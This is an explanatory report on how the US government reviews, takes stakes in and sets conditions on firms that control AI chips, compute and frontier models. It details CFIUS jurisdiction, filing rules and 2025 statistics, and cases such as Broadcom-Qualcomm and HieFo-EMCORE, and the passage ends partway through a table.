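# Government Review, Ownership and Security Conditions for Firms That Control AI Chip Designs and Frontier Models

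## Who controls AI chip designs, training compute and frontier models, and how can control change hands?

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the models trained there. A small number of companies, many of them American, control most of these. Governments concerned about who owns these companies, or who else might gain access to what they control, have three tools. In a national-security review, a government examines a deal for security risk and can approve it, with or without conditions, block it or unwind it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews for foreign investment. Ownership means that the government holds shares in a company or rights to acquire them. Security conditions are binding rules on what a company may do, such as who may see its designs or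 where it may sell, and a government can impose them without owning any part of the company.

The federal government has recently been using the second tool, acquiring stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. At the start of December 2026, the news site Semafor reported that Trump was considering a federal stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

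### From design software to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip for the repetitive arithmetic of training and running models. Engineers draw, simulate and check its circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the three principal suppliers of this software. Chip designers also license ready-made parts. For general-purpose processors, the main licensor is Arm, whose customers build on its instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can execute). RISC-V is an open alternative. These tools and designs require little physical capital, but they are hard to replace because the software, the libraries, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications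 all have to fit together.

Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips and supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to the estimate that Akimitsu (2026) uses in *Artificial Intelligence*. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists about 42,000 employees, 31,000 of them in research and development, and no chip factories. More than half of its engineers work on software. Over 7.5 million developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and its other tools, which gives customers a reason to stay even when a rival chip is cheaper. Chip design IP therefore includes patents, source code, trade secrets and the knowledge of those 31,000 people, as well as drawings. Some of Nvidia's customers have become rivals. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and largely because of them it held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than any other company, according to Epoch AI, a research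 group that tracks AI hardware.

Nvidia sends its designs to factories run by TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai to assemble and test the products. Some of these production stages are far more concentrated than chip design. Akimitsu measures their concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with ten equal firms scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

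On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, design software scores 2,030 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working accelerator, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. The machines that print the finest circuits score about 10,000 because ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker. The US government has considerable power over a sale of Nvidia but little over the ownership of TSMC or ASML, although Nvidia depends on both.

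The finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is again concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) states that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. If the 5% and 90% figures are both roughly right, nearly all of that 90% is American.

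Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are at the end of the supply chain, and several own very little of it. The table combines usage estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership data from its *AI Chip Owners*. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median estimate) | Who owns most of the chips |
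|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

The ranges around these medians are wide (for DeepMind, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order of the top two could easily be reversed. The right-hand column is more certain, and it matters more here because a company that rents out compute can cut off its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use this power by having cloud companies keep records of who trains what and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

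Governments appear in the AI supply chain mostly as customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a network analysis of public data on who supplies whom, places the US military and federal agencies well downstream, alongside Uber and Salesforce. Its data are incomplete, as the study acknowledges.

### What a model developer has that others might want

The most obvious thing to control is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A copy takes up little storage. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

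Weights give their holder only today's model. To make the next one, a company also needs data, training code (the programs and settings that turn data and computing power into a model), and people who know which settings work. Much of that knowledge comes from experiments that never became products. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Some of the results are in files, but many are presumably in people's heads.

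### How control passes

The most direct way to gain control is to buy the company. The buyer gets the designs, the contracts, the right to appoint the board, and the staff for as long as they choose to stay. Nobody can buy a large company quietly, and large companies tend to have takeover defences. Nvidia warns investors that Delaware law, its governing documents and an agreement with Microsoft could delay or prevent a change in control.

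A minority stake costs less and can still give the investor influence if it comes with a board seat or a right to information that other shareholders lack. A director sees product plans and budgets before the public does. Nvidia, a large investor of this general kind, put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, according to a third-party summary of its 10-K filing (2026). That sum alone does not show what rights Nvidia received. Marciniak worries that the same technology company may rent computing power to a developer, own part of that developer and sell a competing model.

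A buyer can also purchase or license a company's assets without acquiring any of its shares. Nvidia made "significant, nonrefundable payments" for a licence to the intellectual property of Groq, a smaller chip company. Nvidia says that building the technology into its own products will take a great deal of engineering and may not work, which suggests why a buyer might want the engineers too. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a firm's technology and recruits its key staff without buying the firm.

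Hiring a firm's engineers also transfers know-how without any licence. Staff who leave may not take documents with them, and nondisclosure agreements forbid them to pass on secrets, but they still remember which approaches failed. Nvidia's staff turnover in fiscal 2026 was 3.7%, which is low for a large employer, but with a workforce of 42,000 that is still about 1,500 people a year.

Control can also change hands through theft. Heim and colleagues list algorithms, model weights and training data among the things an attacker could steal from a data centre. A company whose weights are copied still has them, so it may not notice the theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applied a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and judged that no AI company had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs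 or its own insiders. Keeping out a capable state takes level four or five. His judgement is two years old, and some companies may well have improved since.

Purchases, stakes and licences involve signed agreements that officials can ask to see. Officials can learn little from an engineer's resignation letter, and theft leaves them no filing to review.

### What a government may fear

The most common fear is that chips, designs or model weights will leak to a rival government that will use them against one's own. This can happen without a change of ownership. American lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in breach of export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told them that to his knowledge Megaspeed had not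 diverted any chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

A separate concern for a government is that its own country will be unable to get the chips or use the models. Akimitsu argues that this deserves more attention than high prices do. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of a product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even doubling its price would barely change what the chip costs, but without gallium the chip can't be made at all. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

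Governments can cut off the supply of models too, even to friendly countries. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, seeking to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. The US government did not need to own shares in Anthropic to issue the order.

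Running down a firm's research takes longer. A new owner might cut the laboratory's budget to pay off the debt from the purchase, or close the laboratory and keep its patents. Nvidia has spent more than $76.7 billion on research since its founding and now tries to release new data-centre systems every year. At that pace, a designer that stopped investing would stay competitive for perhaps one or two product generations. The owner may be domestic and mean no harm, and the missing products would become apparent only years after officials had approved the deal.

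The last fear is private power beyond public control, and it applies to present owners as much as future ones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) points out that firms at bottlenecks in the supply chain can ration scarce capacity, set licence terms, or refuse to serve particular customers and whole jurisdictions. Akimitsu finds that no model provider has as much as a fifth of usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and reports a low concentration index of about 1,150. One platform is thin evidence about the whole market, but the finding does count against treating model developers as a settled monopoly. The case for monopoly is much stronger in chips and packaging. A review that starts only when someone proposes a deal will not address the power that firms already hold.

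### What a share gives its holder

Government ownership of part of a firm can mean very different things, because a share is a bundle of rights. It may carry a claim on profit, a vote, access to information and, rarely, a veto. Lawyers can separate these rights in almost any way.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 shares and pays out $200 million in profit a year. Its founder holds 600 of the shares, and the government wants some of the other 400.

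| What the government holds | Profit per year | Vote | Information | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary shares | $10 million | 50 votes, against the founder's 600 | What every shareholder gets | None |
| 50 non-voting shares | $10 million | None | What every shareholder gets | None |
| 50 ordinary shares and a board seat | $10 million | 50 votes, plus one director's vote on the board | Board papers | None |
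| One golden share | $0.2 million at most | One vote at most | Whatever the contract grants | Over the decisions that the contract names |

Three of these holdings bring in 5% of the profit. The non-voting shares give the government no say in the company, and the ordinary shares give it a say that the founder can ignore. The golden share earns almost nothing, but the government could use it to stop the company from moving its laboratory abroad.

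An equity stake is a holding of shares, with whichever of these rights come attached. A passive stake has no board seat and no special rights to information or governance. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If that price is $10 and the shares rise to $25, the holder can still buy them at $10, and the holder doesn't have to buy if they fall to $5. A warrant carries no vote until the holder uses it. A golden share is a special share or contract right that lets a government veto specified company decisions, however much of the company it owns.

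The US government now has several kinds of ownership interest in companies. It agreed to take preferred stock and a warrant in MP Materials, a rare-earths producer, that together could come to about 15% of the company, and it has a golden share in US Steel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Its stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel made it the largest single shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Intel's own filing describes that stake as passive, with no seat on the board.

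## How does the United States review a foreign investment for national security?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of government departments and White House offices, reviews some foreign purchases of shares for national security risks. The rights that come with the shares often matter more than their number. A foreign investor with a small passive stake may not have to file anything, while one with half as many shares and a board seat may face months of questions from CFIUS. Only the President can prohibit a deal or order the buyer to sell.

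### Fifty years of widening powers

An executive order created CFIUS in 1975, and at first the committee did little more than monitor foreign investment. Its authority now rests on Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has rewritten in response to particular concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In 1988, Congress responded to Japanese companies buying American defence suppliers with the Exon-Florio amendment, which put the review process into law. In 2007, it responded to a plan by a company from the United Arab Emirates to buy commercial operations at six American ports with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which gave the committee itself a basis in statute.

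Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 amid growing concern about Chinese investment. The act extended review beyond takeovers to certain minority stakes, and to some property in ports and airports or near military bases. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which put most of the act into practice, took effect on 13 February 2020.

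CFIUS has nine full members: the Secretary of the Treasury, who chairs it, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins when a deal involves farmland or food. Commerce, which runs most export controls, and Defense, which buys weapons, therefore review chip and AI cases alongside Treasury, which generally favors foreign investment.

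### Control without a majority

The committee's oldest ground for reviewing a deal is that it could give a foreign person control of a US business. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. That power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal understanding. Important matters include selling the main assets, moving or closing a research laboratory, signing large contracts, setting the rules for secret technical information, and dismissing staff who have access to sensitive technology. A golden share with a veto over any of these could give a foreign holder control.

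The regulation works through several cases in which a foreign investor buys a minority stake.

| Stake | Rights that come with it | Does the investor have control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | To terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | To veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other things | Yes |
| 13% | To appoint one of seven directors, plus standard minority protections | No |
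| 20% | Two standard protections, under an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No |

The standard protections are those that small shareholders commonly ask for to keep a majority owner from stripping the company, such as a right to stop the company from selling all its assets or guaranteeing the majority owner's debts. Control can also depend on whether investors coordinate. Suppose five foreign investors hold 10% each and an American holds the other half. The five have control if they have agreed to vote together, but not otherwise.

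Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that fall well short of control, if the company is a TID (technology, infrastructure and data) business. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site that reprints the rules, a company qualifies if it designs, makes or develops critical technologies, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or collects sensitive personal data about US citizens.

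A minority stake in such a company is a "covered investment" if it gives the foreign investor at least one of the three rights listed in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*. These are access to important non-public technical information; a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director; and any involvement, other than through voting shares, in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. There is no minimum size, so a one per cent stake with an observer's seat is covered. A larger stake with none of these rights is not covered unless it gives the investor control. Some investors with ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom are exempt from this part of the rules.

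### Export controls and the duty to file

CFIUS relies on lists that other officials keep for other purposes to determine which technologies are critical. The definition in eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes everything on the US Munitions List and those items on the Commerce Control List that the government restricts under international agreements or for reasons such as regional stability. A frontier developer's status under CFIUS rules can therefore depend on whether export-control officials have listed its model weights, its training software or hardware it designs.

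If none of these is on a list, the developer may still be a TID business because of its data. Millions of Americans tell chatbots about their health and finances, and a company that stores those conversations may well hold sensitive personal data. CFIUS could then review a foreign investor's board seat, just as it could at a business that makes critical technology. But the investor might have no duty to notify CFIUS, because that duty depends much more on export controls than on personal data.

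Most filings are voluntary. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* makes them compulsory in two situations, at least 30 days before the parties complete the deal. The first is when an investor in which a foreign state has a substantial interest buys a "substantial interest" in a TID business. The second is when an investor gains control of a company with critical technologies, or gains one of the three rights above, and the company would need a licence or other authorisation to export its technology to the investor's home country.

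Under this second test, most of the exceptions that let companies export without a licence do not count. A buyer's owners can also trigger the filing requirement. In one of the regulation's examples, exports to the buyer's country need no licence, but the parties must still file because 25% of the buyer belongs to a citizen of a country to which exports do need one.

The parties generally judge whether a technology is critical as of the day they sign a binding agreement or take a similar earlier step. If officials add the technology to a control list between signing and completion, the change does not create a duty to file. This timing matters for AI models because their export status can change in a week. In June 2026, the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic obtain licences for two models. That demand would not obviously make them critical technologies, since the definition refers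 to items on the control lists and the demand went to one company.

The gap may narrow because the administration said in August 2026 that it would work with Congress to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technology, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). In *CFIUS at 50* (2026), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects the committee to pay more attention to AI model developers, their computing power and chip-design software whether or not the rules change.

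### From filing to decision

Parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice. A declaration is typically no longer than five pages, and CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or say that it can't reach a conclusion. A notice describes the deal and the parties at length, and CFIUS has more time to act on it.

| Stage of a notice | Maximum length | When it happens |
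|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | Always |
| Investigation | 45 days | When CFIUS still has concerns, and usually when a foreign government controls the buyer |
| Extension | 15 days | In extraordinary circumstances |
| President's decision | 15 days | When CFIUS refers the deal to the President |

Throughout these stages CFIUS asks about threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat concerns the buyer, and whether it has the intention and the ability to do harm. The Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of this. Vulnerability concerns the American company, and what about it a hostile owner could exploit. Consequence is the damage to national security if the buyer did exploit it. A deal needs some of each to be dangerous. A hostile state that bought a bakery would be a serious threat with very little to exploit. (One of the declarations that CFIUS assessed in 2024 did in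 fact concern a bakery or tortilla maker.)

CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists considerations that have come up in its cases, and several fit AI companies. These include companies that design integrated circuits, companies in fields with few alternative suppliers, and technology that a buyer might pass on to others. CFIUS also looks at whether one investor is buying several companies in the same supply chain. A 2022 executive order added investment trends across an industry to what CFIUS considers, so a purchase that looks harmless alone may be judged differently if it follows several similar ones.

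If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the President, and many parties abandon the deal at that point. To prohibit a deal, the President must make two findings. The first is that there is credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security. The word "might" makes this a low standard, and the investor need not have done anything wrong. The second is that other laws do not give the government adequate and appropriate authority to address the risk.

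Putting an AI company's technology on an export control list can bring the company within CFIUS's reach. Under the second finding, it can also weaken the case for blocking the deal, because the government could refuse licences for whatever the investor wanted to take abroad. Export licensing would do little, though, to stop an owner from closing the laboratory.

The President must announce the decision publicly. By August 2026, Presidents had prohibited 11 deals, several in semiconductors, though two of the orders never took lasting effect. Courts tend to defer to the President's judgement about security, and Kirkland & Ellis advises companies to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate with the committee. Nearly everything else stays secret. The law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, so outsiders learn about its work mainly from its annual totals.

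Clearance gives a deal a "safe harbour", which means that neither CFIUS nor the President will review it again unless the parties gave materially false information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. This protection is the main reason to file voluntarily. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the government's power to review an unfiled deal never expires. In 2025, the President ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment that it had bought in 2020.

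CFIUS looks for such deals in press reports, commercial databases, tips and intelligence. In 2025 it found thousands of candidates, examined 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. An investor who did not report a small stake therefore had a good chance of not hearing from CFIUS, at least in that year.

### A state fund buys 4% of a frontier developer

Suppose a wealth fund, wholly owned by a foreign state that has no exemption, agrees to buy 4% of an American frontier developer with which it has no earlier ties. Suppose also that the models the developer trains are on an export-control list and need a licence for export to the fund's home country. The developer is therefore a TID business.

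In the first version of the deal, the fund may send an observer to board meetings. The observer can't vote but hears what the directors hear. The deal doesn't give the fund control, but a board observer seat is one of the three rights, so the deal is a covered investment and CFIUS can review it.

The parties must also file under the export test, because the developer would need a licence to send its technology to the fund's country and the fund is making a covered investment. The fund's state ownership does not trigger the duty here. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets two thresholds for that, and the deal must meet both. The state must hold at least 49% of the votes in the fund, and it holds all of them. The fund must also acquire at least 25% of the votes in the developer, but it would acquire only 4%. If the models were not on any export control list and the developer was a TID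 business only because of its users' data, the same fund could take the same observer seat and filing would be voluntary.

The regulation on mandatory filing includes an almost identical example, with a 4% stake and a board observer, and states that the parties need not file. But the example relies on a list of industries that the operative paragraph does not mention. The list is apparently left over from an earlier version of the rule, so it would be dangerous for a lawyer to base advice on the example rather than the paragraph.

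In the second version, the fund gets 4% of the votes but no observer, no access to nonpublic technical information, and no part in decisions about the technology beyond voting its shares, which the rule exempts. CFIUS therefore has no jurisdiction over the purchase, and the parties have nothing to file, even though the buyer is a foreign government and the developer's models are under export control. If the fund later negotiated a board seat or regular technical briefings, the change in its rights could itself be a covered investment, and the parties would have to go through the tests again.

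A state can also invest indirectly, through another company. If the state holds 75% of a company that holds 51% of the buyer, the rule treats that middle company as owning all of the buyer, so the state's share is 75%. If the middle company holds only 49%, the state's share falls to 36.75% (0.75 × 49%), which is below the threshold. When a general partner runs a fund, only the state's share of the general partner counts, so a government could supply nearly all the money in a privately managed fund without having a substantial interest in it.

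The stages for the observer version can take up to 120 days (45 + 45 + 15 + 15) if the parties go straight to a notice, or 150 days if they file a declaration first and CFIUS asks for a notice after 30 days. These totals exclude the two to four weeks that lawyers need to prepare a notice and the time CFIUS takes to comment on a draft and accept the final version. In practice, a notice adds about three and a half to five months to a deal, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

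The process can take longer than 150 days. Parties who run out of time can, with the committee's consent, withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. If the fund withdrew on day 105, just before the case would go to the President, and refiled immediately, a second full round would bring the total to 225 days. Government shutdowns also suspend deadlines. Three lapses in funding between October 2025 and April 2026 did so in active cases for more than 120 days in total.

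### The 2025 figures, and what refiling does to them

CFIUS assessed 140 declarations and reviewed 207 notices in 2025, for a total of 347 filings. It cleared 92 of the declarations (66%, down from 78% the year before) and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices, more than half.

CFIUS attached mitigation measures or conditions to 25 notices, but cleared only 15 with a mitigation agreement. Most of the other ten involved deals that the parties were already abandoning, or temporary protections during a review. In seven cases, the parties abandoned their deal because CFIUS could find no conditions that would remove the risk or because they refused the conditions it proposed. In three more cases, they abandoned it for commercial reasons.

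At the end of the year, the government was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions, many of them from earlier years. Officials made 40 site visits to check on them, down from 79 in 2024. Kirkland & Ellis and Paul, Weiss both think the drop is more likely due to the shutdowns than to a softer policy.

The number of notices overstates the number of deals, because a refiled notice counts again. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, 37 within the same year. Kirkland & Ellis subtracts those 37 and estimates that there were about 170 separate notices. By that estimate, CFIUS cleared 9% of notices with mitigation agreements, compared with 7% by the raw count.

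The total of 347 filings also overstates the number of deals because it counts a deal twice if it starts as a declaration and continues as a notice. With this further adjustment, the filings represent about 274 deals if all 36 requests for a notice produced one within the year. CFIUS doesn't publish a count of deals, but this estimate would fit its statement that it cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage. The 92 cleared declarations and roughly 90 notices that closed without an investigation total 182, which is 67% of about 272 but 52% of 347.

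Refiling distorts the country figures most. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals. Since Canadian investors filed only 15 notices, Kirkland & Ellis infers that the Chinese notices involved about 15 deals at most, and that 18 or more were second or third attempts. The Chinese total therefore probably reflects a smaller number of deals in long negotiations rather than a surge of Chinese buyers.

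The published durations also need caution because they can understate how long a review takes. The median notice that closed during an investigation took 91 days, excluding days lost to government shutdowns. A deal that went through two rounds took well over 90 days, regardless of the duration recorded for its final notice.

Notices involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components rose from four in 2024 to 17 in 2025. Refilings may account for some of that rise, and 2024 looks unusually low, since there were 16 such notices in 2023.

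### The Known Investor Program

Much of this process repeats questions that investors trusted by the government have already answered. In February 2025 President Trump's America First Investment Policy called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, and in May the Treasury started a pilot of its Known Investor Program. Participants, drawn from the most frequent filers, complete a longer questionnaire about themselves than the current rules require. They do so before they have a deal to submit, so that CFIUS can examine them in advance and concentrate on the American company when they file.

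The programme would not change which deals CFIUS can review or the legal process it follows. If the state fund above came from a friendly country and joined, it would still have to file for its observer seat. It might get an answer sooner, but it would have to show that it keeps a verifiable distance from foreign adversaries. Dechert warns investors not to assume that participation guarantees clearance, and Kirkland & Ellis questions whether the programme will save time or only move the paperwork earlier.

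The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026. As of September 2026 it was still reviewing them, and the programme had not gone beyond the pilot.

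## What have US reviews of chip deals stopped, and what does screening cost?

By the Congressional Research Service's count, four of the eleven deals that Presidents have prohibited were in semiconductors. They varied widely in size. Broadcom had lined up $106 billion of debt to buy Qualcomm, while HieFo paid $2.92 million for EMCORE's chip business. The stated reason in some cases was to keep technology out of Chinese hands, but in the Qualcomm case officials also feared that Broadcom would let American research decline.

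### Gallium nitride and the first two orders

In 2016 the President prohibited Grand Chip, a company linked to China's national chip fund, from acquiring Aixtron, a German maker of chip-production equipment. CFIUS can review foreign control of any US business, including the American operations of a foreign company. The concern was gallium nitride, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't blocks China's largest LED chipmaker's $239 million bid*. Manufacturers use the compound in LED lighting, and the military uses it in radar for missile defence and tracking debris in orbit.

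In September 2017 President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a Chinese investment firm, from buying Lattice Semiconductor, which designs programmable chips. Goodwin's *President Trump Blocks Broadcom's Bid to Take Over Qualcomm* (2018) places the order in a series of cases in which the administration cited security concerns about China. The cases extended beyond chips to a bid for the money-transfer company MoneyGram.

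Gallium nitride came up again in 2026, when China's largest LED chipmaker, Sanan Optoelectronics, and a Malaysian partner gave up a $239 million purchase of the Dutch lighting company Lumileds after CFIUS concluded that the deal posed "irresolvable" risks. An earlier Chinese-led bid for Lumileds had collapsed in 2016. The 2026 deal is not among the eleven prohibitions because the President issued no order. Most deals that CFIUS stops end without one. Buyers from allied countries can be stopped too. CFIUS in effect ended a bid by the German company Infineon for the American chipmaker Wolfspeed over related technology.

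CFIUS did not publish its reasons in the Lumileds case. Tom's Hardware inferred the gallium nitride explanation, which is plausible given the earlier cases. But LED and radar factories need different designs and processes even when they start from the same material, and outsiders can't tell how much Lumileds' know-how would have helped a weapons maker.

### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

Qualcomm designs chips for phones and wireless networks and licenses its patents to other manufacturers. Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, tried to take over Qualcomm without the Qualcomm board's agreement. Broadcom asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect six new directors, a majority of the board, who would then approve a merger.

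Qualcomm filed a notice with CFIUS on its own, without Broadcom, on 29 January 2018. It was resisting Broadcom's hostile bid, so it had a strong incentive to make the risks look as serious as possible. On 4 March, two days before the shareholders were due to vote, the Treasury widened the review to the whole takeover, and CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting for 30 days.

The U.S. Treasury Department explained its reasoning the next day in its *Letter From Treasury Department To Broadcom And Qualcomm Regarding CFIUS* (2018). The letter is one of the few public documents in which officials explain their thinking about a chip deal at length, although much of the reasoning remained classified. The unclassified part is largely about research budgets.

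The argument starts from Qualcomm's position in 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks. Qualcomm usually spent more on research than any other semiconductor company except Intel. That research gave it, and through it the United States, considerable influence in the bodies that set mobile network standards. A company that shapes a standard often owns patents that everyone who follows the standard must license.

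CFIUS thought Broadcom might run Qualcomm as a private equity firm would, cutting long-term investment to raise short-term profit. The $106 billion of debt would have been the largest corporate acquisition loan on record. At an illustrative interest rate of 4%, the merged company would have owed $4.24 billion a year in interest. The Treasury also pointed out that Broadcom's research spending had fallen after earlier acquisitions. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had called Qualcomm's licensing model "broken", although licensing paid for much of Qualcomm's research.

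If Qualcomm then fell behind, the Treasury expected Chinese companies to compete for its place. Huawei already owned about 10% of the patents essential to 5G. The United States would have lost ground this way even if nobody had stolen or exported Qualcomm's designs.

The Treasury was also worried about Broadcom's relationships with unnamed foreign parties. The fear of leakage may well have come from these relationships, but the details were classified. The Treasury was worried about supply too, because Qualcomm was the only supplier on some classified defence contracts.

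The public evidence that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research was fairly thin. The Treasury's letter cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over a dozen years, but that ratio mostly shows Broadcom bought many companies. The claim that research fell after those purchases is more relevant, but the letter gives no figures for it, and a merged company can sometimes cut duplicated work without losing anything. The Treasury also relied on allegations by former employees and on Qualcomm's own prediction of what Broadcom would do to Qualcomm's licensing.

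Broadcom replied that it would maintain Qualcomm's spending on 5G research and create a $1.5 billion fund to train American engineers. CFIUS could in principle have asked Broadcom to make that promise binding, but such a condition would be difficult to enforce. Officials can check whether a company spends a given sum on research, but it would be much harder to check whether the company still backs the risky projects that might matter in ten years.

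Meanwhile Broadcom was moving its legal home to the United States. If it had finished the move, it could have argued that there was no longer a foreign buyer for CFIUS to review. The interim order required five business days' notice before any step toward the move. Broadcom broke this rule at least three times, according to a second Treasury letter, dated 11 March and attached to Qualcomm's *Form 8-K* (2018). The Treasury also wrote that its investigation had "so far confirmed" its concerns, but it published no new evidence.

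President Trump prohibited the takeover on 12 March, 42 days after Qualcomm's filing and on the day CFIUS officials were due to meet Broadcom's chief executive. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* also disqualified all 15 people Broadcom had listed as possible directors. Broadcom had not yet bought Qualcomm, so the government had no purchase to undo and only had to keep Qualcomm's existing board in place.

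In the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision Regarding Broadcom's Takeover Attempt* (2018), the Secretary said the decision rested only on the facts of this transaction. But the reasoning could apply to any chip designer or frontier developer whose lead depends on heavy research spending. CFIUS can apply that reasoning only when the owner is foreign, so it would have had no authority over an American buyer with the same debts and the same plans for Qualcomm.

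### A $2.92 million deal, undone after 20 months

EMCORE, a New Jersey company that makes navigation equipment for aircraft and weapons, used to make optical chips from indium phosphide, which carry data as light in telecoms networks and AI data centres. It had already discontinued that business when it sold what was left of it to HieFo on 30 April 2024. HieFo was a new company led by EMCORE's former vice-president of engineering, Genzao Zhang. The price was $2.92 million, plus some liabilities that HieFo took over (EMCORE 2024).

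HieFo is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. For CFIUS, however, a US company counts as foreign if a foreign person controls it, as Duffy, Slack and colleagues, in *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*, point out. The President found that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo. (Broadcom's move to the United States might therefore not have settled the question of jurisdiction, although Broadcom had public shareholders rather than one controlling person.)

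Neither company told CFIUS about the sale. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *White House Orders Divestiture Of Digital Chip Business Following CFIUS Investigation* (2026) dates the investigation to 2025. HieFo filed only after the CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals examined the sale. That team investigated 98 unreported deals in 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer*.

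The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* cites the risks that HieFo might obtain EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and that it might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. On 2 January 2026, 20 months after the sale, the President ordered HieFo to give up everything it had bought. The table compares the terms of the White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, with what may no longer be recoverable after 20 months of ownership.

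| What HieFo acquired | What the order requires | What may be lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
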